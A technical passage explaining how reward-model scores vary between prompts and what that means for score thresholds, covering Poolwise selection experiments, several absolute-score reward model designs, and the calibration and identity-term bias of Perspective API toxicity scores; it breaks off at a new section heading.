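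However, real offsets are unlikely to be completely arbitrary. The same network scores the answers to every prompt, so what it learns about clear or correct answers from one prompt probably affects its scores for others. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the resulting difference in scores between prompts reflects quality.

### Measuring the quality of a mixed selection

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed their protocol, Poolwise, to answer this question. They pool the answers to all prompts, keep the 30% with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of the kept answers. They separately report within-prompt accuracy, the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that the model orders correctly, excluding pairs with equal ratings. To estimate uncertainty, they resample the prompts many times and repeat the selection each time.

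The main data come from HelpSteer, in which people rated the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. The validation set has 378 prompts with four answers each, or 1,512 answers, and the 30% rule keeps 454 of them. A random selection has an average rating of 2.83, while selecting by the human ratings gives an average of 3.73.

The researchers tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tulu-3 and two Skywork models had learned from pairs of answers, while ArmoRM, URM and DPA had learned from ratings of individual answers. The sets of answers the six models selected had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, which achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over random selection.

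To explain the shortfall, the researchers kept each model's ranking of answers within each prompt and calculated the best number of answers to take from each prompt. Taking those numbers would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.035 to 0.055. About nine tenths of the shortfall therefore came from taking too many answers from some prompts and too few from others. No real model could recover all of it, because the calculation uses the ratings themselves, and each rating is one annotator's opinion.

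### Training with and without prompt means

Ratings of individual answers can supply the information that pairs leave out. Suppose a prompt has n answers with scores rⱼ and ratings hⱼ, and let eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ be the errors. Their average square splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²,

where a bar marks the average over the answers to that prompt. The first part measures errors in the differences between answers, and the second measures the error in their general level. If the ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4 and the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2, every error is −2. The first part is then 0 and the second is 4. The model orders these answers perfectly but places them all two points too low.

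Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to train three otherwise identical versions of a reward model. The correct-mean version minimizes both parts, which is ordinary regression on the ratings. The permuted version replaces h̄ with the average rating of another prompt. It serves as a control because its training also pulls each prompt's scores towards a fixed level, but the wrong one. If any fixed level were enough, it would do as well as the correct-mean version. The third version drops the second part, which gives it the same free offset as Bradley-Terry training.

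They trained all three from the language model Qwen3, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each. They repeated every run with five random seeds and tested the models on 1,123 new prompts:

| Size | Prompt means in training | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B | Permuted | 0.747 | 3.234 |
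| 1.7B | Omitted | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B | Correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B | Permuted | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B | Omitted | 0.742 | 3.202 |

The version without means was the best at ordering answers to the same prompt at both sizes. But at 1.7B, the version with correct means selected answers that people had rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the version without means (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and it scored higher with every seed. Answers selected at random from this pool have an average rating of 2.850, so correct means increased the gain over random selection by almost a third. The version with permuted means did no better than the one without means at 1.7B and slightly worse at 0.6B, so the benefit came from the information in the means.

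The researchers reused training settings, such as the learning rate, that they had chosen for the correct-mean version, so separate tuning might narrow the gap. But the version without means had the highest within-prompt accuracy under these settings, so the settings can't have been a bad fit for it.

A second experiment included Bradley-Terry training, with its settings tuned separately. The researchers trained 1.7B models on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind, and tested them on the HelpSteer validation prompts. When each model picked the best of four answers to a prompt, the correct-mean model's choices were rated only 0.016 points higher on average than the Bradley-Terry model's, well within the margin of error. When the models selected the top 30% of answers from the whole pool, the correct-mean model's advantage was 0.180 points (interval 0.124 to 0.244).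 Two models that choose about equally well among answers to one prompt can therefore differ considerably when they select from answers to many prompts.

Means from HelpSteer2 helped even though its ratings show almost no difference between prompts. Knowing the rating of one answer in a pair barely helps predict the rating of the other. The pair's mean still depends on how good both answers are, so a model that reads both can learn from it.

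For released models, judging by within-prompt accuracy led to a smaller loss in answer quality. The researchers chose one of nine models using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. Choosing the model by the quality of the 30% of answers it scored highest, rather than by within-prompt accuracy, led to selected answers rated 0.040 points higher. This gain disappeared when they left out the 57 prompts whose four answers all had the same rating. Such prompts don't affect within-prompt accuracy, but a filter still has to keep or reject their answers.

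### Subtracting each prompt's mean score

Since a free offset can harm selection, removing it looks like an obvious repair. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on the six released models. For each HelpSteer prompt, two small language models wrote six reference answers each, the reward model scored all twelve, and the researchers subtracted the average from the scores of the four original answers. The order within each prompt stayed the same. The quality of the selection fell for all six models:

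| Reward model | Kept answers replaced | Average rating of answers added | Average rating of answers dropped | Change in average rating of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| URM | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| DPA | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

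The last column is the share of answers replaced times the difference between the ratings of the added and dropped answers. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. The loss appeared whether the researchers kept 10% of the pool or 70%.

Selection got worse because prompts differ in how good their answers are. For example, suppose an easy question has two answers that deserve ratings of 3 and 4, a hard one has two that deserve 0 and 1, and the scores match these ratings exactly. If the reference answers have the same averages, 3.5 for the easy question and 0.5 for the hard one, subtracting those averages turns both pairs of scores into −0.5 and 0.5. A filter that keeps half of the pool then takes one answer from each question, with an average rating of 2.5. With the original scores, it would have kept both answers to the easy question, with an average of 3.5. Similarly, in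 the HelpSteer selections, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 kept answers came from the third of prompts with the best answers after the subtraction, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst.

The two Skywork models lost the most, so their prompt means evidently contained useful information, even though the models were trained on pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss had not fixed their offsets. The researchers also tested predictors that use only information about the prompt and so can't distinguish between answers to it. For the two Skywork models, these predictors selected answers with ratings of 3.05 and 3.15, well above random selection, while predictors that used only the scores after subtraction reached 2.94 and 2.95. For the other four models, the predictors that used the scores after subtraction did better.

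Another check compared each prompt's average score with its average human rating. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.58 for the six models, partly because both averages describe the same answers. When the researchers took the scores from one half of a prompt's answers and the ratings from the other half, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The human ratings of two such halves correlate at only 0.38, so the scores captured much of what the ratings can reliably show about differences between prompts. The correlation also depends on the model seeing the question. When one fixed instruction replaced every prompt, the correlation without splitting the answers fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

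Reward models' average scores also differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to answer quality. In HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variation in human ratings, but 45% to 65% of the variation in scores from the 18 released models examined. In HelpSteer2, they account for almost none of the variation in human ratings, but 34% to 64% of the variation in scores from the six main models. Prompt length explains some of the excess. All 17 models tested gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half of HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. People rated those answers only about 0.05 standard deviations lower.

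Subtracting each prompt's whole mean removes the real differences between prompts along with the spurious ones, and the researchers found no good way to separate them. For each model, they tried subtracting only a fraction of the mean, using half of the prompts to choose the fraction. The best fraction was zero in 11 of 12 cases and 0.1 in the other. They also fitted formulas that give separate weights to a prompt's mean and to an answer's distance from that mean. On new prompts, using these formulas instead of the raw scores changed the average rating of the selected answers by between −0.011 and +0.018 points.

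If real differences between prompts cause the loss, it should be smaller where people see few such differences, as in HelpSteer2. The evidence for this is mixed. HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, so the researchers subtracted the other answer's score instead of a reference mean. This lowered the average rating by 0.03 and 0.01 points for the two Skywork models, but by 0.13 to 0.24 for the other four. In HelpSteer, subtracting the score of one other answer lowered the average rating by 0.19 to 0.30 points. A single score is a noisy estimate of a prompt's average score, which may explain why subtraction didn't raise the rating even in HelpSteer2.

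Subtraction also led to worse selections on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. It lowered the share of selected answers that passed by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points for the six models. All six answers passed for 218 of the 541 prompts and all six failed for another 54, so for half of the prompts it matters only whether a filter selects an answer, not which one. On news summaries, which were scored on how much of the important content they covered, five of the six models did worse after subtraction, and ArmoRM was practically unchanged. Two commercial language models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse HelpSteer answers after subtraction, as did WildReward-8B, whose developers aimed for scores comparable across prompts.

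The size of the loss depends on which model writes the reference answers. With six references from a third language model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss from subtraction was 0.02 to 0.26 points. Correcting for a prompt's mean score is therefore awkward, because the mean partly depends on the model that wrote the references.

Nobody has yet shown that better selection of this kind leads to a better language model. The researchers filtered one pool of training data twice, once with raw scores and once after subtraction. Only 30% of the answers selected by either method were selected by both. They then trained a 1.7B model on each set, and both models won 50% to 51% of comparisons with the original model. However, the test could hardly have detected a difference, because the two language models used as judges gave consistent verdicts on at most 27% of prompts when the order of the answers was swapped.

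### Carrying a threshold to new prompts

Within a single pool, keeping the top 30% of answers is the same as setting a threshold at the lowest score kept. On a different pool, the two rules can give different results. If every answer is bad, the top-30% rule still keeps 30% of them, while a fixed threshold might keep none, which is often what an engineer wants. But if a new version of the reward model added 5 to every score, the top 30% would stay the same and the old threshold would be 5 points too low. The Poolwise results therefore describe what a threshold can achieve on the pool used to set it, and using that threshold on other prompts needs a separate test.

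Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran such a test by setting a threshold that keeps 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer's validation prompts. They then applied it unchanged to the other half and to HelpSteer2. These are the results for one of the two halves:

| Reward model | Share kept, other half of HelpSteer | Share kept, HelpSteer2 | Average rating of kept answers, original half | Average rating of kept answers, HelpSteer2 |
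|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 25.7% | 46.0% | 3.330 | 3.342 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 30.2% | 32.6% | 3.304 | 3.390 |
| Tulu-3 | 29.9% | 49.1% | 3.233 | 3.251 |
| ArmoRM | 26.2% | 53.5% | 3.384 | 3.285 |
| URM | 27.4% | 57.5% | 3.276 | 3.373 |
| DPA | 29.0% | 54.4% | 3.312 | 3.214 |

The share of answers above the threshold stayed near 30% on prompts from the same dataset. On HelpSteer2 it rose to about half for five of the six models, so an engineer who had planned for a fixed amount of training data would have had far more than needed. The average rating of the kept answers changed by at most 0.1 points. A fixed threshold should keep more answers if HelpSteer2 contains more good ones, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because the two datasets differ in the source of their answers, their raters and their rating procedure.

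The researchers also fitted a separate threshold to limit the share of kept answers rated below 2. On HelpSteer2 this share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models. That margin is generous, since Skywork-V2 stayed within it even though its share rose from 0.4% to 4.0%. For DPA, one of the two models that exceeded it, the share rose from 0.4%, about one answer in the original half, to 8.0%.

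## Reward models trained to give absolute scores

A reward model's scores need a fixed zero and a fixed unit for one threshold to work on every prompt. The zero is the score that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and the unit is the difference in quality that one point represents. Bradley-Terry training fixes the unit, because a one-point difference always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, but it allows the zero to differ between prompts.

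Recording how strongly a judge preferred one answer to another still doesn't give the scores a fixed zero. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on such graded comparisons, but its loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. To set the zero, developers need labels for individual answers, comparisons between prompts, or outcomes they can count.

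### Two designs from 2023

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe how Meta trained its open chat models with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. Meta also tagged the prompts that were likely to draw unsafe answers. With S for the safety score and H for the helpfulness score, the combined score was

R(x, y) = S(x, y) if the prompt x has the tag or S(x, y) < 0.15, and H(x, y) otherwise.

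If an answer to an untagged cooking question scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, it therefore received 0.8. If the same answer scored 0.1 for safety, it received 0.1.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision 0.89), but 45% of all unsafe answers scored above it (recall 0.55). Meta collected this data to study safety, whereas the threshold makes a difference only on untagged prompts. Unsafe answers to those prompts are presumably rarer, which would lower the precision.

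The developers then applied the logit function, log(R / (1 − R)), to the combined score, which turns 0.15 into −1.73, and shifted and scaled the results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Like any global correction, it couldn't remove offsets between prompts.

Training the safety model only on pairs of answers would not have determined where zero fell on its scale. In an appendix, Touvron and colleagues report that adding a second loss term for telling safe answers from unsafe ones improved the recall of unsafe answers at a score threshold of 0.5.

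Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made such a term central to the method they describe in *Safe RLHF*. Their cost model gives each answer a cost C, and here a higher number means more harmful. Annotators marked which of two answers was more harmful and also labelled each one as harmful or harmless. If C₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer, C₂ the cost of the other, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one, then

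loss = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂).

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two costs. The other two are small when harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs, so adding the same offset to both costs for a prompt now changes the total loss. For two harmful answers with costs of 2 and 1, the three terms are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, which total 0.75. Subtracting 3 from both costs leaves the first term at 0.31 but raises the others to 1.31 and 2.13 because both signs are now wrong, and the total rises to 3.75.

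The zero is therefore roughly the point at which an answer is as likely to be harmful as harmless, given the mix of answers in the training data. The unit is less clear because C is trained for two purposes at once. The sign terms alone would make C the log-odds that an answer is harmful, while the first term makes differences in C the log-odds that a judge calls one answer worse than another.

A cost model trained on all three rounds of Dai and colleagues' data ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly and gave about 86% of answers the right sign. The test answers came from the same rounds of data collection, so these figures don't show where the zero would lie for a new kind of prompt. The scale of the scores also matters, because the method limits the language model's average cost. If the limit is zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of +9.

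### Comparing answers to different prompts

Another way to tie prompts together is to keep the pairs but draw the two answers from different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. In their version, the probability that answer y₁ to prompt x₁ beats answer y₂ to prompt x₂ is

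σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)).

Adding an offset c(x) to every score changes this difference by c(x₁) − c(x₂), which is zero only if the two prompts have the same offset. If enough comparisons link the prompts, the scores are determined up to one constant for the whole dataset, which an engineer can allow for when setting the threshold.

Sun and colleagues recommend comparing answers across prompts for another reason, which is that it should produce fewer wrong labels. They assume that a judge picks the better of two answers with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in quality and β is the judge's skill. If the quality of answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/β, judges label about 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average quality of answers also varies between prompts, with the same standard deviation, answers to different prompts are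 further apart in quality on average, and the share of correct labels for cross-prompt pairs rises to 72.5%.

This assumes that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the difference in quality. People may find it harder to compare a poem with tax advice than to compare two poems, even if the two poems are closer in quality.

Sun and colleagues also propose a simpler loss that treats the two answers in a comparison as separate examples for a classifier, one labelled "won" and the other "lost". With the usual classification loss, a pair contributes

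−log σ(r(winner)) − log σ(−r(loser)),

and the classifier's log-odds of winning serve as the reward. This appears to fix the zero, because an answer with a score of 0 has an even chance of winning. But if all pairs come from the same prompt, every comparison produces one win and one loss, so exactly half of the examples for each prompt are wins, however good or bad its answers are. The classifier then has no reason to give higher scores to the answers to an easy question, most of which are good, than to the answers to a hard one. Its scores resemble those that remain after subtracting each prompt's mean, which lowered the quality of selection in the Poolwise experiments. Only comparisons between prompts can make a win mean that an answer is good by the standard of the whole dataset.

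The researchers did more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets of requests, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models stood in for human judges, and the researchers added noise so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. They used each new reward model to pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt and measured the improvement with the stand-in judge. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

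Training on pairs from different prompts also led to better choices than training on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. It was much smaller when the researchers built same-prompt pairs from the best and worst of ten answers.

These results do not show whether the method is useful for thresholds, because offsets have no effect on a choice among 500 answers to the same prompt. Using reward models as stand-in judges is also a problem, because a reward model that compares answers to different prompts applies the offsets it learned in training, and a new model trained on those comparisons will learn the same offsets.

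### Predicting a rating from 1 to 9

A bounded rating scale might seem to supply the missing zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that reads a prompt and an answer, along with instructions for rating the answer from 1 to 9, and gives a probability for each of the nine digits. The score is the average rating under these probabilities. The training data consist of pairs, and the loss is −log P(chosen > rejected), with

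P(chosen > rejected) = Σᵢ P(chosen = i) × P(rejected < i).

For example, suppose the model assigns equal probability to ratings of 8 and 6 for the chosen answer, and to ratings of 7 and 3 for the rejected answer. An 8 beats both possible ratings of the rejected answer and a 6 beats only the 3, so the probability that the chosen answer rates higher is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If all four ratings were two points lower, the probability would still be 0.75. The loss therefore still lets all the ratings shift by the same amount, as long as they stay within the scale. If the scores have a stable level, it must come from the instructions and from what the underlying language model had already learned about ratings.

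The researchers fixed the level of the ratings by adding the labels "bad" (ratings 1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) and "good" (7 to 9). The simpler of their two methods counts only pairs of ratings that fall within the labelled ranges. If the chosen answer in the example above is labelled good and the rejected one bad, only the combination of 8 and 3 counts, and the probability falls to 0.25. If all the ratings are two points lower, no combination counts and the probability is zero.

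As a side effect, once both answers are in the right ranges, the loss no longer rewards the model for moving them further apart. The full method, Region Flooding Tuning, restores that incentive by widening the set of rating pairs that count so that it forms a triangle.

For general data, GPT-4o scored answers on several criteria, such as truthfulness. The researchers averaged these scores, converted the averages to quality levels, and marked incorrect answers to mathematics and coding tasks as bad. The scale's zero and unit therefore depend largely on GPT-4o's scoring, and also on the range of ratings chosen for each level. In a variant that used ratings from 0 to 9 and began "good" at 6 instead of 7, the average benchmark result changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but a threshold of 6 would have a different meaning in each version.

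The labels made the levels more accurate but didn't improve ranking overall. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% without the labels and 73.9% with them on four benchmarks that compare answers to the same prompt. The researchers also converted scores to the three levels and compared them with checked labels for answers in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The ECE was 26.7% for the language model before reward training, 10.6% after training on pairs, and 5.2% after training with the level labels.

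In another test, experts selected 100 good and 100 poor answers. The model trained only on pairs generally scored the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below 5. Adding the labels to training moved most scores to between 7 and 9 for the good answers and between 1 and 3 for the poor ones.

Both tests probably make the method look better than it is. The second omits answers of middling quality, which a threshold is most likely to misclassify. The paper also leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known contamination, meaning that training data for reward models may overlap with the test. Neither test applies a threshold set on some kinds of prompt to other kinds.

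### Learning from user satisfaction

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives its absolute labels from what users wrote after each answer in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82% contained no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, classified each message as explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. Removing the neutral cases left about 186,000 answers, each with a satisfaction level y from 1 to 4.

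The reward model estimates three probabilities for each answer: that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. With P(y > k) for these estimates, the loss for one answer is the sum of three ordinary classification losses,

loss = −Σₖ log qₖ, where qₖ = P(y > k) if the true level is above k, and 1 − P(y > k) otherwise.

The score is the expected level, 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3). If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. The loss doesn't compare the answer with a second one, so raising every score for one prompt increases the loss unless the labels support the higher scores.

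The scale's zero and unit come from the satisfaction levels, which reflect the researchers' choices as well as the users' reactions. Positive cases make up about 30% of the final data, far more than in the original conversations, because the researchers searched for them in the neutral category and left out the other neutral messages. Under the labelling instructions, gpt-oss-120b could also judge the answer itself when a message was unclear. A score of 2.6 therefore does not predict how an ordinary user would react.

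Users also object to some answers that a developer wants. Many complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on about 572 of these refusals, or 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on a test of whether it scores a refusal above a harmful answer. It also lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher.

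Peng and colleagues directly tested whether scores are comparable between prompts. They pooled 948 answers from conversations held out of training, about half with positive feedback and half with negative, and calculated the AUROC across all of them. WildReward did significantly better than several models trained on pairs. A single threshold depends on this kind of pooled ranking, but the paper reports no error rates at a fixed threshold. The test also favoured WildReward because the prompts and labelling method matched those used in its training. The researchers had removed negative cases that seemed to reflect only personal taste.

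A test on other data was less encouraging. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward to select the top 30% of answers in HelpSteer, their average rating was 3.24, within the range of the six main models in the study. Subtracting each prompt's mean score lowered WildReward's result by 0.165 points, so its means carried information about quality, but no more visibly than those of the other models. The two tests may differ partly because HelpSteer's annotators rated helpfulness, which is not quite the same as user satisfaction.

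WildReward's low ECE of 2.8% doesn't show that its absolute scores are calibrated either. Peng and colleagues converted the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt into a probability, and any offset shared by both scores cancels in that difference.

### Scores as probabilities of success

A process reward model scores a partial solution after each step of reasoning. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) interpret this score as the probability that a given language model will reach the correct final answer if it continues from that point. Interpreted this way, the score has a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's rating scale.

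Researchers can estimate this probability by having the language model continue the same partial solution many times and calculating the fraction of final answers that are correct. If 2 of 8 continuations are correct, the estimate is 0.25.

Park and colleagues compared such estimates with the scores of two process reward models, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM. Both often gave scores that were too high. In some cases the error was close to 1, meaning that the reward model gave a score near 1 when the language model almost always failed. The overestimation was worse for weaker language models and for problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, which are harder than the problems the reward models were trained on. This is partly because a strong language model can finish a solution that a weak one can't, but the reward model gives the same score whichever one will continue, so the score can't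 be right for both.

Overestimates do no harm when a system only picks the highest-scoring solution. They matter when it uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

If a score of 0.5 is the true probability that an attempt is correct, a system needs 5 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If the true probability is only 0.1, it needs 29 attempts, and 5 give it just a 41% chance.

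Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate for correcting the scores. It can't lower a score of 0.8 on a hard problem while leaving 0.8 on an easy one alone. They instead retrained the last layer of the reward model on success rates obtained by counting. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For the quantile β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

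β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p).

At β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high adds 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the loss, while one that is 0.2 too low adds only 0.02. The loss is lowest when the true success rate is above the prediction about 90% of the time, so the model learns to give cautious estimates, which suit a system that would otherwise stop too early. Park and colleagues report smaller calibration errors than with the other methods they tried. They also saved computation without reducing accuracy by generating more solutions only where the estimate was low.

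*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces quantile regression with a method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another. The method guarantees that the quantiles are in the right order, so the 10% quantile is never above the 50% quantile. It improved calibration substantially over quantile regression, but only for process reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

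Ma and colleagues tested their method on moderately difficult problems from MATH-500 and harder ones from the AIME, so unlike most of the other designs, it has been tested outside its usual range. Those problems were still mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. A program can't check a poem or a piece of medical advice this way, so a reward model can't learn its scale from a count of successes.

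## The scores of Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Many developers get harm scores from an outside service instead of training their own model. Perspective API, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint are two free services that take a text and return scores between 0 and 1. Developers who set a threshold on those scores can't inspect the training data and may not learn when the model changes.

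### What a Perspective score means

Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores comments for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers users no direct help in moving to another tool.

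Perspective API is trained on comments labeled by people, according to a copy of its documentation in *Google*, a page of ModsysML's notes for developers. Between three and ten people judge each comment, and the label is the share who call it toxic, so the label is 0.6 if six out of ten do. The documentation accordingly interprets a score of 0.9 as meaning that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic.

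The share of readers who call a comment toxic differs from the probability that the comment is harmful. Suppose the model predicted the shares perfectly, and an operator counts a comment as harmful if most readers call it toxic. Every comment with a score of 0.6 would then be harmful, whereas only 60% of them would be if the score were a calibrated probability. The operator therefore can't compare the score directly with the threshold that the formula derives from how serious each kind of error is.

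Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that the scores match the share of readers who would find a comment toxic. They report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If a score of 0.9 is the probability that a comment in such a dataset is toxic, it is much too high for ordinary forums, where toxic comments are less common. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) collected 1.8 million forum comments and had people label them. Of these comments, 8% are toxic. Correcting for that base rate lowers 0.9 to 44% and 0.7 to 17%, assuming that the datasets differ only in their base rates.

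Jigsaw recommends different thresholds for different uses. Its documentation, as reproduced by ModsysML, suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for researchers who filter toxic text out of training data, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. A platform with few moderators might hold comments scoring 0.9 or higher for review, while a large team might spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7. Jigsaw advises against fully automated moderation, but the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, a plugin for a commenting system, rejects every comment that scores above a single threshold, 0.8 by default.

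A threshold that suits one language can fail in another. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97, so every threshold Jigsaw recommends would flag only the English version. They also cite Gervais and colleagues (2025), who compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress and found that no threshold worked well. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high. The poor result is partly because political incivility is not quite what Perspective was built to measure.

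### Harmless comments that mention identity groups

Early versions of Perspective often gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned gay people or other frequently attacked groups. In an example from a Jigsaw presentation, a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. A site that rejects comments scoring above 0.8 would block this one.

Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, proposed three measures to locate such errors. They call the comments that mention a group the subgroup and all other comments the background. Each measure is an AUROC, but they differ in where the toxic and the harmless comments come from:

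| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | A low value points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | Poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | False flags in the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Missed toxic comments in the group |

The two cross-group measures detect offsets. In the earlier example, where every score in group B was too high, B has a subgroup AUC and a BNSP AUC of 1, but a BPSN AUC of 0.

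Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to 77,000 simple sentences that Jigsaw had generated from templates with 50 identity terms. Half of the sentences were clearly toxic and half clearly harmless. They compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce this bias:

| Identity term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BNSP AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
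|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

Version 1 almost always scored toxic sentences containing "homosexual" above harmless sentences containing the word. But it scored those harmless sentences above toxic sentences from the background more often than not.

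These measures use no threshold, but they do limit the error rates that a shared threshold can produce. Let T be the share of toxic background sentences that a threshold flags, and F the share of harmless subgroup sentences that it flags. In a fraction T × (1 − F) of all pairs, the toxic sentence is flagged and the harmless one is not, so the toxic one has the higher score. This fraction can't exceed the BPSN AUC, which gives

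F ≥ 1 − (BPSN AUC) / T.

At a threshold that catches 90% of the toxic background sentences, version 1 must therefore flag at least 1 − 0.43/0.9, or 52%, of the harmless sentences containing "homosexual". The same reasoning applied to wrongly ordered pairs gives an upper limit,

F ≤ (1 − BPSN AUC) / (1 − T).

For "straight", the BPSN AUC rounds to 1.0, so it is at least 0.995, and the same threshold flags at most about 5% of the harmless sentences. A separate, higher threshold for sentences containing "homosexual" would have removed most of the false flags, since the subgroup AUC was 0.98.

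Jigsaw retrained the model instead. It added harmless comments containing the affected words to the training data, where those words had appeared too often in toxic comments. This reduced the offset without removing it. In version 6, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" still outscored a harmless background sentence in about 95% of comparisons, down from nearly all of them in version 1. The remaining offset causes few false flags at a high threshold but could cause many at a low one.

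Perspective did worse on real comments than on the templates. Borkan and colleagues had people label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the forum comments. Among comments under 100 characters about gay or lesbian people, version 1 gave the toxic and harmless ones almost the same range of scores. It ranked these comments poorly, so a separate threshold for the group would have helped little. Version 6 did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had added the most training data, but its results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Some groups also attract more abuse than others. About 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% overall, so a somewhat higher average score for the group is justified.

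### Published results that changed after updates

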